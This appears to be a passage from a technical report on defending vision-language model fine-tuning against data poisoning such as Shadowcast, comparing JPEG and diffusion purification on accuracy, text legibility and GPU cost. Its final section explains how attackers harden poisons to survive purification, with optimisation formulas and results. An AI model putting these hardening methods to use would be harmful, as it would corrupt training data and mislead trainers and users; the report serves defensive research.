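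Differences in the trusted data used to train a diffusion purifier can also distort comparisons. The BridgePure and ECLIPSE studies both tested AVATAR, a 2023 diffusion defence, on the same kind of coarse poison, but accuracy reached 88% in the BridgePure study and only 27% in the ECLIPSE study. In the BridgePure study, AVATAR's diffusion model had learned from the clean originals of all 50,000 training photos. In the ECLIPSE study, AVATAR's results are identical to those of ECLIPSE's own diffusion step, which suggests that its model had learned from only the small trusted set. A defender who had all the clean originals would not need to purify the poisoned copies, so the 88% result is little evidence of how well AVATAR would work in practice.

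### Watching for label changes

Repeated purification can also help find the poisoned images. *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) first trains a classifier on the suspicious data so that the classifier learns any trigger. The method then adds noise to each training image up to step 150 and denoises it, five times in a row, saving ten partly denoised versions from each round. The classifier labels all 50 versions.

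A clean photo should keep its label throughout purification. For a poisoned photo, the classifier gives the attacker's label until purification has removed the trigger, then gives the true one. DataElixir treats an image as suspicious if the second most common label the classifier gives it appears at least five times. It then identifies the attacker's target label, replaces the poisoned images with purified versions and corrects their labels.

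With 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 poisoned, DataElixir found about 98% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean ones. Attack success averaged 1.5% over eight attacks, and clean accuracy was 93%. The triggers ranged from a visible patch to patterns designed to go unnoticed, and nearly all of the attacks also gave the poisoned images a wrong label.

The method detects poisoned images by a change in label, so it would probably miss Shadowcast. The poisoned VLM labels the altered photo of Biden "Biden" both before and after purification.

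DataElixir also failed, with attack success at 99.8%, when its diffusion model had been trained on images with the same visible trigger, a small patch. Against Narcissus, however, Bhat and colleagues' diffusion purifier held attack success to about 3% or less, even when its own training images carried patterns at least as strong as those it had to remove. A purifier probably learns to redraw a distinct patch more easily than a faint pattern. It is still safer not to train a purifier on data from the suspected source.

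### Image generators

Styborski and colleagues studied textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new object. They found that JPEG alone could not restore normal learning from protected photos, but it made other defences work considerably better.

Styborski and colleagues combined JPEG compression with two changes to training. They trained only at the generator's high noise levels, because the protective poisons acted mainly at the low and middle ones. They also calculated the loss only on the part of each photo that showed the object, because the poisons had drawn learning towards the background. Together, the three steps outperformed earlier defences against six poisons and matched training on clean photos.

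The BridgePure study tested a different kind of generator training, fine-tuning on an artist's style. It protected 20 paintings with the public tools Glaze and Mist, and trained the purifier on only five or ten other paintings by the same artist. A generator fine-tuned on the purified paintings no longer produced the irregular patterns and blocks that the protection had caused. This result was judged mainly by eye, so it is harder to compare with the classifier results.

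### Differences from VLM training

Tests on low-resolution images make purification look easier than it is. At diffusion step 100, noise averaged over a square 5 pixels wide is about as strong as a perturbation of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 photo holds about 40 such squares and a 336 by 336 image holds about 4,500, so an attacker has far more ways to draw a pattern on the larger image that is coarse enough to show through the noise. Small images also make JPEG look more effective, since a CIFAR-10 photo contains only 16 of its 8 by 8 brightness blocks.

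With only ten classes, accuracy doesn't show how badly the picture is damaged. A classifier can still recognise a blurry truck, so its accuracy may barely change, while a VLM may also have to read the sign on the truck's door. The attacks also differ, since gradient matching must get one photo misclassified, whereas a VLM attacker can aim for a false name, a misleading argument or a refusal.

A model trained from scratch is harder to poison than one with a frozen, public encoder, because its features keep changing. JPEG at quality 75 was much less effective in the classifier test with fixed features. But purification also reduces accuracy on clean images more when a model is trained from scratch. At $\sigma = 0.25$, Hong and colleagues' classifiers lost about 20 percentage points this way, compared with less than one when fine-tuned. A pretrained VLM might therefore tolerate stronger purification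 than classifiers trained from scratch, at least on questions that do not depend on fine detail.

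## Loss of small text and other fine detail

Purification can make small print unreadable while the rest of the picture still looks fine. On questions about text in unattacked photographs, diffusion purification has lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 59 percentage points. The loss depends mainly on the noise level and on whether the purifier shrinks the image first.

### Why thin strokes disappear

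The letters "c" and "e" differ by a short crossbar, which in small print may be three pixels wide and one pixel high. If the crossbar is 40 levels darker than the paper on the 0 to 255 scale, the sum of its squared pixel differences from the paper is $3 \times 40^2 = 4{,}800$. For a poison that changes all 64 pixels of a JPEG block by 8 levels, the sum is $64 \times 8^2 = 4{,}096$. By this measure, the crossbar is about as strong as the perturbation the trainer wants to remove.

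Such a thin bar also spreads its energy over all the vertical frequencies in the block, including the highest, which JPEG rounds most coarsely. In a flat area, quality 75 keeps enough coefficients for the bar to stay visible. At quality 25, the coefficients for the upper half of the vertical frequencies round to zero and the bar becomes a faint smudge. Black print on white paper has several times the contrast and stays much clearer.

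Diffusion purification buries the bar in noise. Suppose someone has to tell "c" from "e" using only the $n$ pixels where the bar would be, and both letters are equally likely. If the bar has contrast $k$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel, even the best possible method makes an error with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{k\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this error rate for a bar of three pixels.

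| Noise level | Noise per pixel (0 to 255 scale) | Errors, bar 40 levels darker | Errors, bar 100 levels darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 43 | 21% | 2% |
| Step 200 | 92 | 35% | 17% |
| Step 400 | 259 | 45% | 37% |

Doubling the width and height of the letter gives the bar four times as many pixels. At step 100, this lowers the error rate for the fainter bar from 21% to about 6%. Large lettering is therefore much safer, and shrinking an image before purification is risky.

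A denoiser can also use the surrounding strokes and letters to reconstruct a damaged letter. But many purifiers use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photos, few of which show much text, so the model probably reproduces the look of lettering better than the spelling of words. Where noise has hidden part of a letter, such as its crossbar, the model fills in a plausible shape. The result can be a sharp but wrong letter, which is harder to notice than one smudged by JPEG compression.

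### Accuracy on questions about text in photographs

TextVQA is a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign. Fu and colleagues compared it with VQAv2, whose questions about photographs are more general, using 500 random images from each. The table shows percentage accuracy on unattacked images.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 |
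|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 74.5 | 23.8 | 48.5 |
| Trainable JPEG layer | 34.6 | 68.8 | 23.4 | 46.8 |
| DiffPure | 20.9 | 67.3 | 13.6 | 45.1 |
| DiffCAP | 28.3 | 70.3 | 18.6 | 46.3 |

With DiffPure, LLaVA-1.5 lost 44% of its accuracy on text questions but only 10% on general ones. After purification, the model was about as accurate on images perturbed by 4/255 (22.2%) as on clean ones, so nearly all of the remaining loss came from the purifier rather than the attack.

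DiffCAP did better because it usually adds less noise. In a smaller test that used the minimum noise level Fu and colleagues set for larger perturbations, DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean TextVQA images from 36.9% to 25.1%.

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues published tests with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes photos at close to their original resolution. Their protocol, AgenticPure, measures the accuracy lost on clean photos, first with 250 TextVQA questions, each about a different photo, and then with up to 1,000 new questions. They combined the answers from several purified copies of a photo either by taking the most common answer (a vote) or by scoring every answer separately and averaging the scores.

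| Purifier | Scoring | Clean cost, first questions (points) | Clean cost, new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, image shrunk to 256 by 256 | Vote over 8 | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| Divide and Conquer, 200 steps, full-resolution tiles | Average of 4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps, full-resolution tiles | Average of 4 | 10.8 | not reported |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps, full-resolution tiles | Vote over 20 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
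| SSNI, full-resolution tiles | Vote over 10 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| DiffCAP, full-resolution tiles | Vote over 8 | -0.8 | -0.1 |

Shrinking did by far the most damage. In a photo 1,024 pixels wide, it reduces a letter 20 pixels high to 5 pixels before the purifier adds any noise. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also found VLMs highly sensitive to distortions from image resampling.

SSNI and DiffCAP do little damage to clean images because they add much less noise than Divide and Conquer. Lin and colleagues tested protection by perturbing 126 TextVQA photos by up to 8/255, without adapting the attack to the diffusion purifiers. Accuracy was 23% with no defence, 61% with DiffCAP, 85% with SSNI and 88% with four-step Divide and Conquer. SSNI therefore protected nearly as well as Divide and Conquer with less damage to clean images, though it remains weaker against coarse perturbations.

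The four-step purifier's small drop in clean score may not carry over to other models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking lowered the score by 58.8 points, and the four-step purifier on full-resolution tiles lowered it by about 26. SSNI and DiffCAP again lowered it by about 2 points or less. A trainer would need to measure the drop on the VLM they plan to fine-tune.

### Why a stored training set gets no benefit from voting

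Suppose a sign stays readable in 70% of purified copies of an image, and the VLM gives the same wrong answer for all the others. A majority vote over 20 copies is then right at least 95% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. A trainer who stores only one copy of each image has a 30% chance of storing an unreadable one, and has no other copies to vote over during training.

The 10.8-point drop is therefore more relevant to training than the 4.0-point drop, although both come from the same purifier. Lin and colleagues obtained the larger figure by scoring four copies separately, so it estimates the average drop for a single copy. The figures for SSNI and DiffCAP, like the 4.0-point figure, come from votes, and their single-copy drops may be larger.

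If the trainer made a fresh purified copy for every pass, the model would see a readable sign most of the time, whereas with a single stored copy it might never see one. It would still train on the unreadable copies, however. The trainer could instead make several copies, have a VLM read each one and store a copy whose text still matches the answer, but this takes several times as much purification work.

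### Exempting documents and screenshots

Purification mostly harms text, so a trainer could avoid most of the loss in clean performance by leaving documents and screenshots unpurified. Lin and colleagues purified only the tiles containing text in 150 TextVQA photos, using a fixed noise level of step 200. The loss in clean performance was 1.13 times that from purifying the whole photo, a difference within the margin of error. Purifying everything except the text tiles caused no measurable loss.

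The text is also where an attack on reading is most effective. Lin and colleagues perturbed only the letter strokes and a two-pixel margin around them, by up to 8/255. The VLM then answered wrongly on 64% of 50 photos that it had previously answered correctly. When they moved the same stroke shapes to random places without text, the attack succeeded on only 5% of 21 photos. The 64% includes extra optimisation that the control did not get, but with equal optimisation the attack on the strokes still succeeded 50% of the time.

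These attacks suggest that the exemption could let through poisons that target reading, such as one that teaches a model to misread prices. They were carried out at inference and counted any wrong answer as a success, so they do not show that perturbed lettering could make a photo of Biden look like Trump to a vision encoder.

If the trainer exempts whole images that contain text, an attacker could place a poisoned photo of Biden inside a screenshot of a news page, and the trainer would leave its perturbation untouched. Exempting only the text tiles is safer because the trainer would still purify most of the photo, but the attacker could add captions or watermarks to enlarge the exempt area. Using a gentler purifier on text, such as SSNI, seems better than leaving the text unpurified.

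### JPEG quality and reading

Ordinary JPEG settings probably damage text less than strong diffusion purification does, but there is little evidence on this. A search found no results for VLM accuracy on clean TextVQA images at fixed JPEG qualities such as 50 or 75.

In their attack tests, Lin and colleagues compressed perturbed TextVQA photos that the VLM could read without a defence. At quality 10, accuracy was still 76.7%, even though they counted only the most damaging of several perturbations for each photo. Perturbations meant to cause errors are unlikely to make text easier to read, so compression alone probably lowered accuracy on these photos by at most about 23 points. The loss should be smaller at quality 50 or 75.

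Vision-language models read text much less accurately at the lowest JPEG qualities. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, used JPEG only at qualities 1 to 6. On OCRBench, a text-reading benchmark with 1,000 questions, an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 311 at quality 6 and 173 at quality 1. The same model scored 467 on images from a learned compression method, so JPEG at quality 6 lowered its score by at least 156 points.

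They also tested compression methods that use a diffusion model to rebuild the image and, like purifiers, replace lost detail with plausible detail. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, JPEG lowered the OCRBench score by an average of 335 points, and three diffusion methods lowered it by 400 to 662. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, JPEG lowered the score by 13 points and the diffusion methods by only 3 to 5. The diffusion methods produced much smaller files, which gives JPEG an advantage in the text comparison. But the contrast between the two benchmarks fits the idea that diffusion models preserve a scene better than its exact lettering.

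Tests of other distortions suggest which kinds of damage matter most. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, applied 18 distortions to images with text, adjusting them to about the same strength on a perceptual measure. Averaged over six VLMs, pixelation removed 46% of the original accuracy, a blur that scrambles nearby pixels removed 45%, and Gaussian noise removed 12%. They did not include JPEG, but coarse JPEG resembles pixelation and blur more than it resembles noise.

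Under the worst distortion in the main test, models kept 68% of their accuracy on charts, tables and geometry diagrams, compared with 83% on documents, signs and similar images. A trainer who tests purification only on street signs could therefore miss much of the damage.

Mild compression does not always reduce accuracy. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well VLMs recognise typographic properties, such as fonts, at JPEG qualities 75 and 10. Gemini-3-Flash lost up to 10.2 points, while GPT-5.2 improved from 53.5% to 61.8% with mild compression. Recognising fonts is a different task from reading words and depends even more on the exact shape of the strokes.

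### Detail in pictures without text

Small objects, faces and textures can degrade in the same way as lettering. In Lin and colleagues' shopping test, the agent had to choose the correct one of five product photos, each 176 by 176 pixels. On 200 unattacked pages, JPEG lowered the agent's score by 4.0 points at quality 75, 5.0 at quality 50 and 7.5 at quality 10. Diffusion at a fixed noise level lowered it by 1.0 point at step 100, 4.0 at step 200 and 15.5 at step 400. The margins of error are several points wide, but gentle diffusion seems to do no more harm than ordinary JPEG on photos like these.

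Fu and colleagues also measured how much purified photos differed from the clean originals. For OpenFlamingo on one set of photos, DiffPure's output had a typical pixel error of about 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 9 for DiffCAP. The attack had changed each pixel by at most 4. These purification errors may be hard to notice in grass or hair, but they can change a small logo or the features of a distant face.

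When Liu and colleagues purified all the images in their OVEN retrieval database, accuracy on unattacked questions fell from 82% to 70%, or six more wrong answers out of 50. These questions ask what a picture shows, such as which building or animal, and do not test reading. Purification may also have made the right database entries harder to retrieve, so the loss may not come entirely from the VLM misinterpreting the purified images.

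### Answers that quote text the image no longer shows

All these losses in clean performance come from models that receive purified images at inference. If a trainer purifies only the training data, the fine-tuned model will still receive ordinary images from users. A VLM that could already read text in images before fine-tuning may keep most of this ability, especially if its vision encoder is frozen. The inference figures therefore do not show how much reading accuracy a fine-tuned model would lose.

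Purifying images for training carries a separate risk because the answers paired with them stay unchanged. Suppose an answer quotes the phone number on a shop sign, and purification changes some of the digits in the image. Training still makes the model more likely to output the original number. Since the model can't read the full number from the purified image, it must either memorise the example or learn what phone numbers on such signs usually look like.

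The training loss explains why this teaches the model to guess. Let $\hat{x}$ be the purified image, $t$ the question and $y$ the answer. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies $p(y \mid \hat{x}, t)$. If the purified image no longer determines the text, these frequencies are spread over the plausible answers. The trained model then outputs a likely answer without a caveat, because its training data contains no answers such as "the text is unreadable".

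If one answer in ten quotes text from the image and purification makes 11% of these texts unreadable, then roughly 1% of the training images will no longer match their answers. That is close to the poisoning rate at which the Shadowcast attack succeeded. These mismatches should do less harm than the same number of poisons, since they do not all push the model towards one answer. But shrinking images to 256 by 256 pixels could raise the share of mismatched examples to about 4%.

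A search found no experiment that fine-tuned a VLM on purified images with their original answers and measured how often it invented text. In the closest training result, Miao and colleagues saw a model repeat memorised answers after training on heavily blurred photos, but that test did not involve reading.

VLMs already rely partly on language patterns when they transcribe text at inference. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and asked five VLMs to transcribe them. Every VLM's transcriptions differed more from the text on the page than those of either of two traditional text-recognition programs. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which studies historical Uruguayan documents, warns that relying on language patterns can become a liability when pages are badly degraded.

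Guessing from context can also recover lost text, which makes the loss easy to overlook. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes a test on documents converted to low-resolution greyscale JPEGs with a stamp across the page. A traditional text-recognition program's score fell from 0.825 to 0.244, while a VLM still reached 0.756, partly by restoring standard prefixes from context. On real scans, the VLM could not restore identifiers that follow no convention. Phone numbers, prices and serial numbers have the same problem, and a wrong guess can look normal.

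A trainer can check for mismatches by having a VLM answer each question before and after purification. If the VLM read the text quoted in the answer correctly only before purification, the trainer can drop the example or change the answer to say that the text is unreadable. This check should not discard a successfully purified Shadowcast example, because the purified image of Biden would match its caption better than the poisoned one did.

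## Compute cost for a whole dataset

JPEG compression takes very little compute, even for hundreds of thousands of images. Purifying the same images with a diffusion model can take anywhere from less compute than the fine-tuning run to dozens of times more, depending mainly on how many times the denoising network runs.

### The cost formula

Suppose a trainer has $N$ images and cuts each into $K$ tiles. The purifier runs its network $S$ times per tile, each run takes $\tau$ seconds, and $P$ graphics processors (GPUs) share the work. The job then takes

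$$T = \frac{N \times K \times S \times \tau}{P}$$

seconds. Adding GPUs shortens the wait but not the total work, which engineers usually count in GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour).

The formula leaves out smaller tasks such as loading the images. *FlowPure* (2025) supports this simplification. In its comparison of purifiers on small images, the number of network runs largely determined each purifier's time, except for one method that also had to compute gradients.

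The formula also fits Lin and colleagues' published timings for purifiers on H100 GPUs. Their 200-step purifier took 45.57 seconds on a shopping page of 15 tiles, or about 0.015 seconds per tile per step. It took 63.70 seconds on a TextVQA photo, which implies about 21 tiles at the same speed, close to the 20 needed for a photo of 1,024 by 768 pixels.

### How tiling multiplies the cost

With tiles 256 pixels wide that start every 224 pixels, an image of width $W$ and height $H$, both at least 256, needs

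$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{W-256}{224} \right\rceil + 1\right)\left(\left\lceil \frac{H-256}{224} \right\rceil + 1\right)$$

tiles, where the brackets mean rounding up. A photo of 640 by 480 pixels needs 6. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels and needs 176. At 0.015 seconds per tile and step, that page would take about 11 seconds with four steps and 9 minutes with 200.

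More overlap also costs more. If a new tile starts every 128 pixels, the shopping page needs 28 tiles instead of 15.

Shrinking each image to a single tile avoids the extra computation of tiling. With the four-step purifier, a shopping page took 0.29 seconds when shrunk and 1.05 seconds when tiled. Tiling took only about 3.6 times as long despite using 15 times as many tiles, probably because some work is the same for both and a single small tile leaves much of an H100 idle. A trainer cleaning a whole dataset could process many shrunken images at once, which should bring the ratio closer to 15. But shrinking to 256 by 256 pixels did the most damage to text.

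If a VLM shrinks every image to a fixed input size, the trainer can use less compute by shrinking the images to that size before purifying them. For an input of 336 by 336 pixels, this leaves 4 tiles per image. The model would have lost the extra resolution anyway, but purification would still damage small letters more than it would at full size.

### Measured times and a LLaVA-sized dataset

LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning mix contains about 665,000 samples. The table shows how long purifiers took per image and how long they would take to purify 665,000 images once at the same speed.

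| Purifier and images | GPU | Seconds per image | GPU-hours for 665,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 4 steps, shopping page shrunk to one tile | H100 | 0.29 | 54 |
| Lin and colleagues, DiffCAP, tiled shopping page | H100 | 0.57 | 105 |
| Liu and colleagues, OVEN retrieval database | A100 | 0.99 | 183 |
| Lin and colleagues, 4 steps, tiled shopping page | H100 | 1.05 | 194 |
| Lin and colleagues, 4 steps, tiled TextVQA photo | H100 | 1.41 | 260 |
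| Wang and colleagues, BridgePure, ImageNet photos | A100 | 2.2 | 398 |
| Wang and colleagues, DiffPure, ImageNet photos | A100 | 2.6 | 476 |
| Lin and colleagues, SSNI, tiled shopping page | H100 | 12.35 | 2,281 |
| Lin and colleagues, 200 steps, tiled TextVQA photo | H100 | 63.70 | 11,767 |

LLaVA-1.5's mix should need less compute than estimated, because 665,000 is the number of samples and the trainer needs to purify each distinct image only once. Several samples can share one image, and others can contain only text. If each image appeared in two samples on average, every figure in the last column would halve. The photos may also be smaller than those in TextVQA. With 6 tiles per image instead of about 20, the four-step purifier would need roughly 100 GPU-hours for 665,000 images.

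Suppose the fine-tuning run uses eight GPUs for 20 hours, or 160 GPU-hours. Four-step purification, at 260 GPU-hours, would then take 1.6 times as much GPU time as the training it protects. The 200-step version would take over 70 times as much, or two months on the same eight GPUs. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the two purification jobs would cost about $780 and $35,000.

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about a large job. They purified 335,135 images in the OVEN database in about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs, and they consider this too much compute to be practical for large deployments. That judgement seems too pessimistic for fine-tuning, since the job took only 92 GPU-hours and a trainer could reuse the purified images. It is more convincing for pretraining datasets, which are much larger. A billion images at 1.41 seconds each would take about 390,000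 GPU-hours.

### Why some published times mislead

Timings for a single image can greatly overstate the GPU time needed for a large dataset. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure took 5.12 to 15.36 seconds per CIFAR-10 photo on an older V100 GPU, in proportion to the noise level. At that rate, the 50,000 training photos would take 71 to 213 GPU-hours. But one photo of 32 by 32 pixels uses very little of a GPU's capacity. When Wang and colleagues purified 64 ImageNet photos together on an A100, DiffPure took 2.6 seconds per photo, even though the photos were much larger.

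The number of denoising steps can also be a poor guide to running time. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SSNI used only two denoising steps but took 12.35 seconds per page. Most of that time probably went on estimating the noise level for each tile, which also requires network runs. Fu and colleagues report that DiffCAP used about two-thirds fewer diffusion steps than DiffPure, but the time per image fell by only about half, from 2.3 to 1.1 seconds, so part of the time does not depend on the number of steps.

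Branch and colleagues report that PureVQ-GAN, which redraws an image in one pass, is more than 50 times faster than purifiers that need hundreds of steps. They give no table of timings, and their images were only 32 by 32 pixels. Even a 50-fold speed-up over the 200-step purifier on TextVQA photos would cut the time to about 1.3 seconds, close to the 1.41 seconds that four-step diffusion takes. A trainer would also need a version of PureVQ-GAN that works on large, varied images, whereas the diffusion purifiers can use an existing public model.

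### JPEG on ordinary processors

In *From JPEG to CUDA Batch*, Iglovikov (2026) measured how fast software can prepare training images on a rented machine with 16 virtual processors and one small GPU. In one test, the software decoded each ImageNet photo, cropped it to 224 by 224 pixels, applied JPEG compression at quality 50, and delivered the result to the GPU. It processed 4,036 images per second with the compression and 4,476 without it, a slowdown of about 10%.

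At 4,036 images per second, 665,000 images take under three minutes. Iglovikov maintains the software that reached that speed, but the widely used Pillow library reached 3,566 images per second, which would take just over three minutes.

Full-sized photos take longer. A 1,024 by 768 photo has almost 16 times as many pixels as the crop, so the job might take about 45 minutes if all the work slowed down in proportion. That estimate is probably too high, because the benchmark already included decoding the full ImageNet photo before cropping it. But the benchmark read the files into memory beforehand and did not save the results, so a real job would also need time to read from and write to disk.

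A separate benchmark, *Need for Speed* (2025), gives a similar result. Pillow decoded 775 JPEG images per second on an Apple M4 Max, a chip used in laptops. At that speed, decoding 665,000 images takes about 14 minutes. Even if encoding took several times as long, a trainer could process the whole dataset in an afternoon without a data-centre GPU.

JPEG compression takes little compute, so it is easy to make copies of the dataset at several quality settings, although testing each copy against a poison may take another fine-tuning run.

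### Choices that change the cost

Using fewer denoising steps saves the most compute. Lin and colleagues cut the time per TextVQA photo 45-fold by using 4 steps instead of 200, with about the same loss of accuracy on clean photos. Stronger purification took longer in Nie and colleagues' DiffPure tests, but it need not with a few-step purifier.

The trainer can purify the images once, store them, and reuse them in every later run. Storage is a minor problem compared with compute. Uncompressed, 665,000 photos of 1,024 by 768 pixels would need about 1.6 terabytes, and lossless compression would reduce this.

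Drawing fresh noise for every pass through the data multiplies the GPU time needed for purification by the number of passes. Three passes at 1.41 seconds per image would take about 780 GPU-hours. A training run that goes through 665,000 images in 20 hours uses about 9 images per second, so purifying them during training without slowing the run would take 13 additional H100s. JPEG compression can run during training, since the machine in Iglovikov's test processed images more than 400 times as fast as this run would use them.

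Making several copies of each image increases GPU time in the same way. The four-step purifier's smaller loss on text came from a vote over 20 copies. Making that many would take about 28 seconds per photo, or about 5,200 GPU-hours for 665,000 photos. Making five copies and storing the most readable one would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, plus the time for a VLM to read them.

A trainer can also purify only images from untrusted sources. If those make up a tenth of the data, the compute falls from 260 GPU-hours to 26. This is safe only if the trainer knows where the images came from and nobody could have altered the trusted ones. The model may also learn to associate purification artefacts with the subjects or answers common in the untrusted data. Applying JPEG compression, which takes little compute, to all images and diffusion only to untrusted ones would give the trusted images some protection,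 but the two groups would still have different artefacts.

Training a dedicated purifier adds a fixed amount of compute, however many images it later purifies. BridgePure, which learns from pairs of unprotected and protected images, took about 24 hours to train on one A100 for its ImageNet test. Spread over 665,000 images, that training time is 0.13 seconds per image, much less than the 2.2 seconds needed to purify one.

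### The attacker's cost

Xu and colleagues needed an average of 86 seconds to make one Shadowcast poison on an A4000, a workstation GPU much less powerful than an H100, so fifty poisons take about 72 minutes. The defender has to process all 665,000 images, which takes over 200 times as many GPU-hours with the four-step purifier and almost 10,000 times as many with the 200-step one.

This comparison assumes that 50 poisons are enough for a dataset of any size. In Xu and colleagues' test, those 50 made up about 1.4% of a small training set. The same share of 665,000 samples would be roughly 9,500 poisons, which would take the attacker about 227 GPU-hours to make. The attacker and a defender using four steps would then use similar amounts of GPU time, although the attacker's GPU is cheaper.

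More generally, let $c_d$ be the defender's time per image and $c_a$ the attacker's time per poison. Both sides spend the same total time when the poisoned share of the data is

$$\rho = \frac{c_d}{c_a}.$$

With four-step purification, this is $1.41/86$, or about 1.6%. With 200 steps it is 74%, so the attacker would almost always use less compute. Jian and Yang's condition for successful poisoning also depends on the ratio of poisons to clean examples, which suggests that an attacker may need more poisons as the dataset grows. The size of this increase is uncertain, because much of a large mix may be unrelated to the attacker's subject and do little to counteract the poisons.

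Besides spending GPU time, an attacker has to collect suitable photos, write captions and get the poisoned examples into the dataset. Getting 9,500 examples accepted is likely to be much harder than getting 50 accepted. Poisons that survive purification can also take more computing to make. The defender has to purify the data even if nobody has attacked it, but one purified copy can weaken poisons from several attackers.

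## Poisons optimised to survive purification

An attacker who expects purification can harden the poisons by optimising them so that their effect survives a range of image transformations, such as compression, blur or added noise. Hardening against JPEG is fairly easy. Diffusion purifiers are harder to optimise against, but much easier than early tests suggested.

### Optimising through random transformations

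In ordinary feature collision, the attacker compares the encoder's features for the poison with those for a photo of the original concept, such as Trump. In the hardened version, the attacker first applies a random transformation $T$ to the poison:

$$\min_{x_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\lVert F(T(x_p)) - F(x_o) \rVert_2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p - x_d \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

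$\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over the transformations the attacker wants the poison to survive. Optimising this average is called expectation over transformation. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values does badly on this average, so the optimisation favours patterns that work under most of the transformations. Xu and colleagues describe the technique as an optional step in making Shadowcast poisons.

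JPEG's rounding step gives an attacker no gradient to follow, because a tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded number the same. Xu and colleagues replaced JPEG with a smooth approximation that Shin and Song published in 2017. Lin and colleagues used straight-through rounding, which rounds normally but calculates the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. The general method of running the real defence forwards and approximating its gradient is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

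An attacker whose poison must survive coarse compression has fewer patterns to use. If each pixel can change by at most 8/255, the squared changes to the coefficients of an 8 by 8 brightness block can add up to at most 4,096. If the clean coefficients lie on quantisation points, moving one to a different point takes a change of at least half a quantisation step. The attacker can then move at most 29 of the 64 coefficients at once at quality 60, 12 at quality 20 and 4 at quality 10, where all four are low frequencies.

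### Hardened poisons in training

Xu and colleagues tested Shadowcast poisons optimised to survive JPEG compression by compressing all the training images and fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on them. In most settings, these poisons had higher attack success than ordinary ones, which already survived compression in three of the four tasks. Xu and colleagues again don't state the JPEG quality, so the result may not hold for a trainer who compresses more heavily than the attacker expected. Attack success also rose when they made the poisons using the same random resizing and cropping as the trainer.

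Miao and colleagues optimised their protective poison, DP²-VL, to survive random blur, noise, resizing, cropping and occlusion, but not JPEG compression or diffusion denoising. When they applied one of these five transformations to the protected photos before fine-tuning, the model identified the person in 3% to 32% of test cases, depending on the transformation and its strength. With JPEG compression or the diffusion denoiser DiffPure, it identified the person in 16% to 28%. These figures are for the identity scenario with brief prompts, and a higher figure means a weaker poison.

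The poison therefore resisted JPEG and diffusion about as well as it resisted some of the transformations it was optimised for. Optimising it against random transformations may have also made it more resistant to JPEG and diffusion, but only a comparison with poisons made without those transformations could establish this. The individual figures are also noisy. For example, weak noise appeared to undo more of the protection (20%) than noise twice as strong (15%).

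In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary and hardened versions of the same protective poison. They added the same pattern to every CIFAR-10 training photo in a class, changing pixel values by at most 4, then trained five kinds of classifier on the altered photos. They optimised the hardened version with a differentiable JPEG step at quality 75.

The table gives average accuracy on clean test photos, in percent. The last column is the rise in accuracy due to JPEG, divided by the gap between the poisoned model's accuracy without JPEG and 88.3%, the accuracy of a model trained on compressed clean photos.

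| Training photos | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG 75 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.3 | 88.3 | – |
| Error-maximising poison | 17.6 | 52.9 | 50% |
| Error-minimising poison | 17.8 | 49.3 | 45% |
| Targeted poison | 25.9 | 67.9 | 67% |
| Shared-pattern poison, ordinary | 11.5 | 63.5 | 68% |
| Shared-pattern poison, hardened | 11.8 | 39.1 | 36% |

JPEG undid roughly half to two-thirds of the damage from the ordinary poisons. Hardening the shared-pattern poison cut the share of damage that JPEG undid from 68% to 36%, and without compression the hardened version did as much damage as the ordinary one. The hardened poison was about equally effective at quality 85, where accuracy was 41.5%. Wang and colleagues did not test qualities below 75, although a trainer could easily choose one.

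This setting favours the attacker. When the same pattern appears in 5,000 photos of a class, rounding errors that differ between photos largely cancel out during training, leaving the part of the pattern that usually survives. A malicious poisoner with 50 different photos benefits less from this averaging.

### Hardening for a wider range of JPEG qualities

Results from images perturbed at inference show how much the attacker's choice of JPEG qualities matters. Lin and colleagues perturbed 126 TextVQA photos by up to 8/255 and scored Qwen3-VL-8B on the most harmful of several perturbations for each photo. One perturbation was hardened for JPEG qualities 60 to 95, and they then added another hardened for qualities 10 to 95.

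| JPEG used as the defence | Accuracy, hardened for 60–95 (%) | Accuracy, 10–95 added (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable, quality 10 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 4.5 |
| Differentiable, quality 20 | 70.6 | 58.5 | 12.2 |
| Differentiable, quality 30 | 59.8 | 51.9 | 7.9 |
| Standard, quality 20 | 66.9 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
| Standard, quality 30 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 8.2 |
| Standard, quality 50 | 47.9 | 47.1 | 0.8 |

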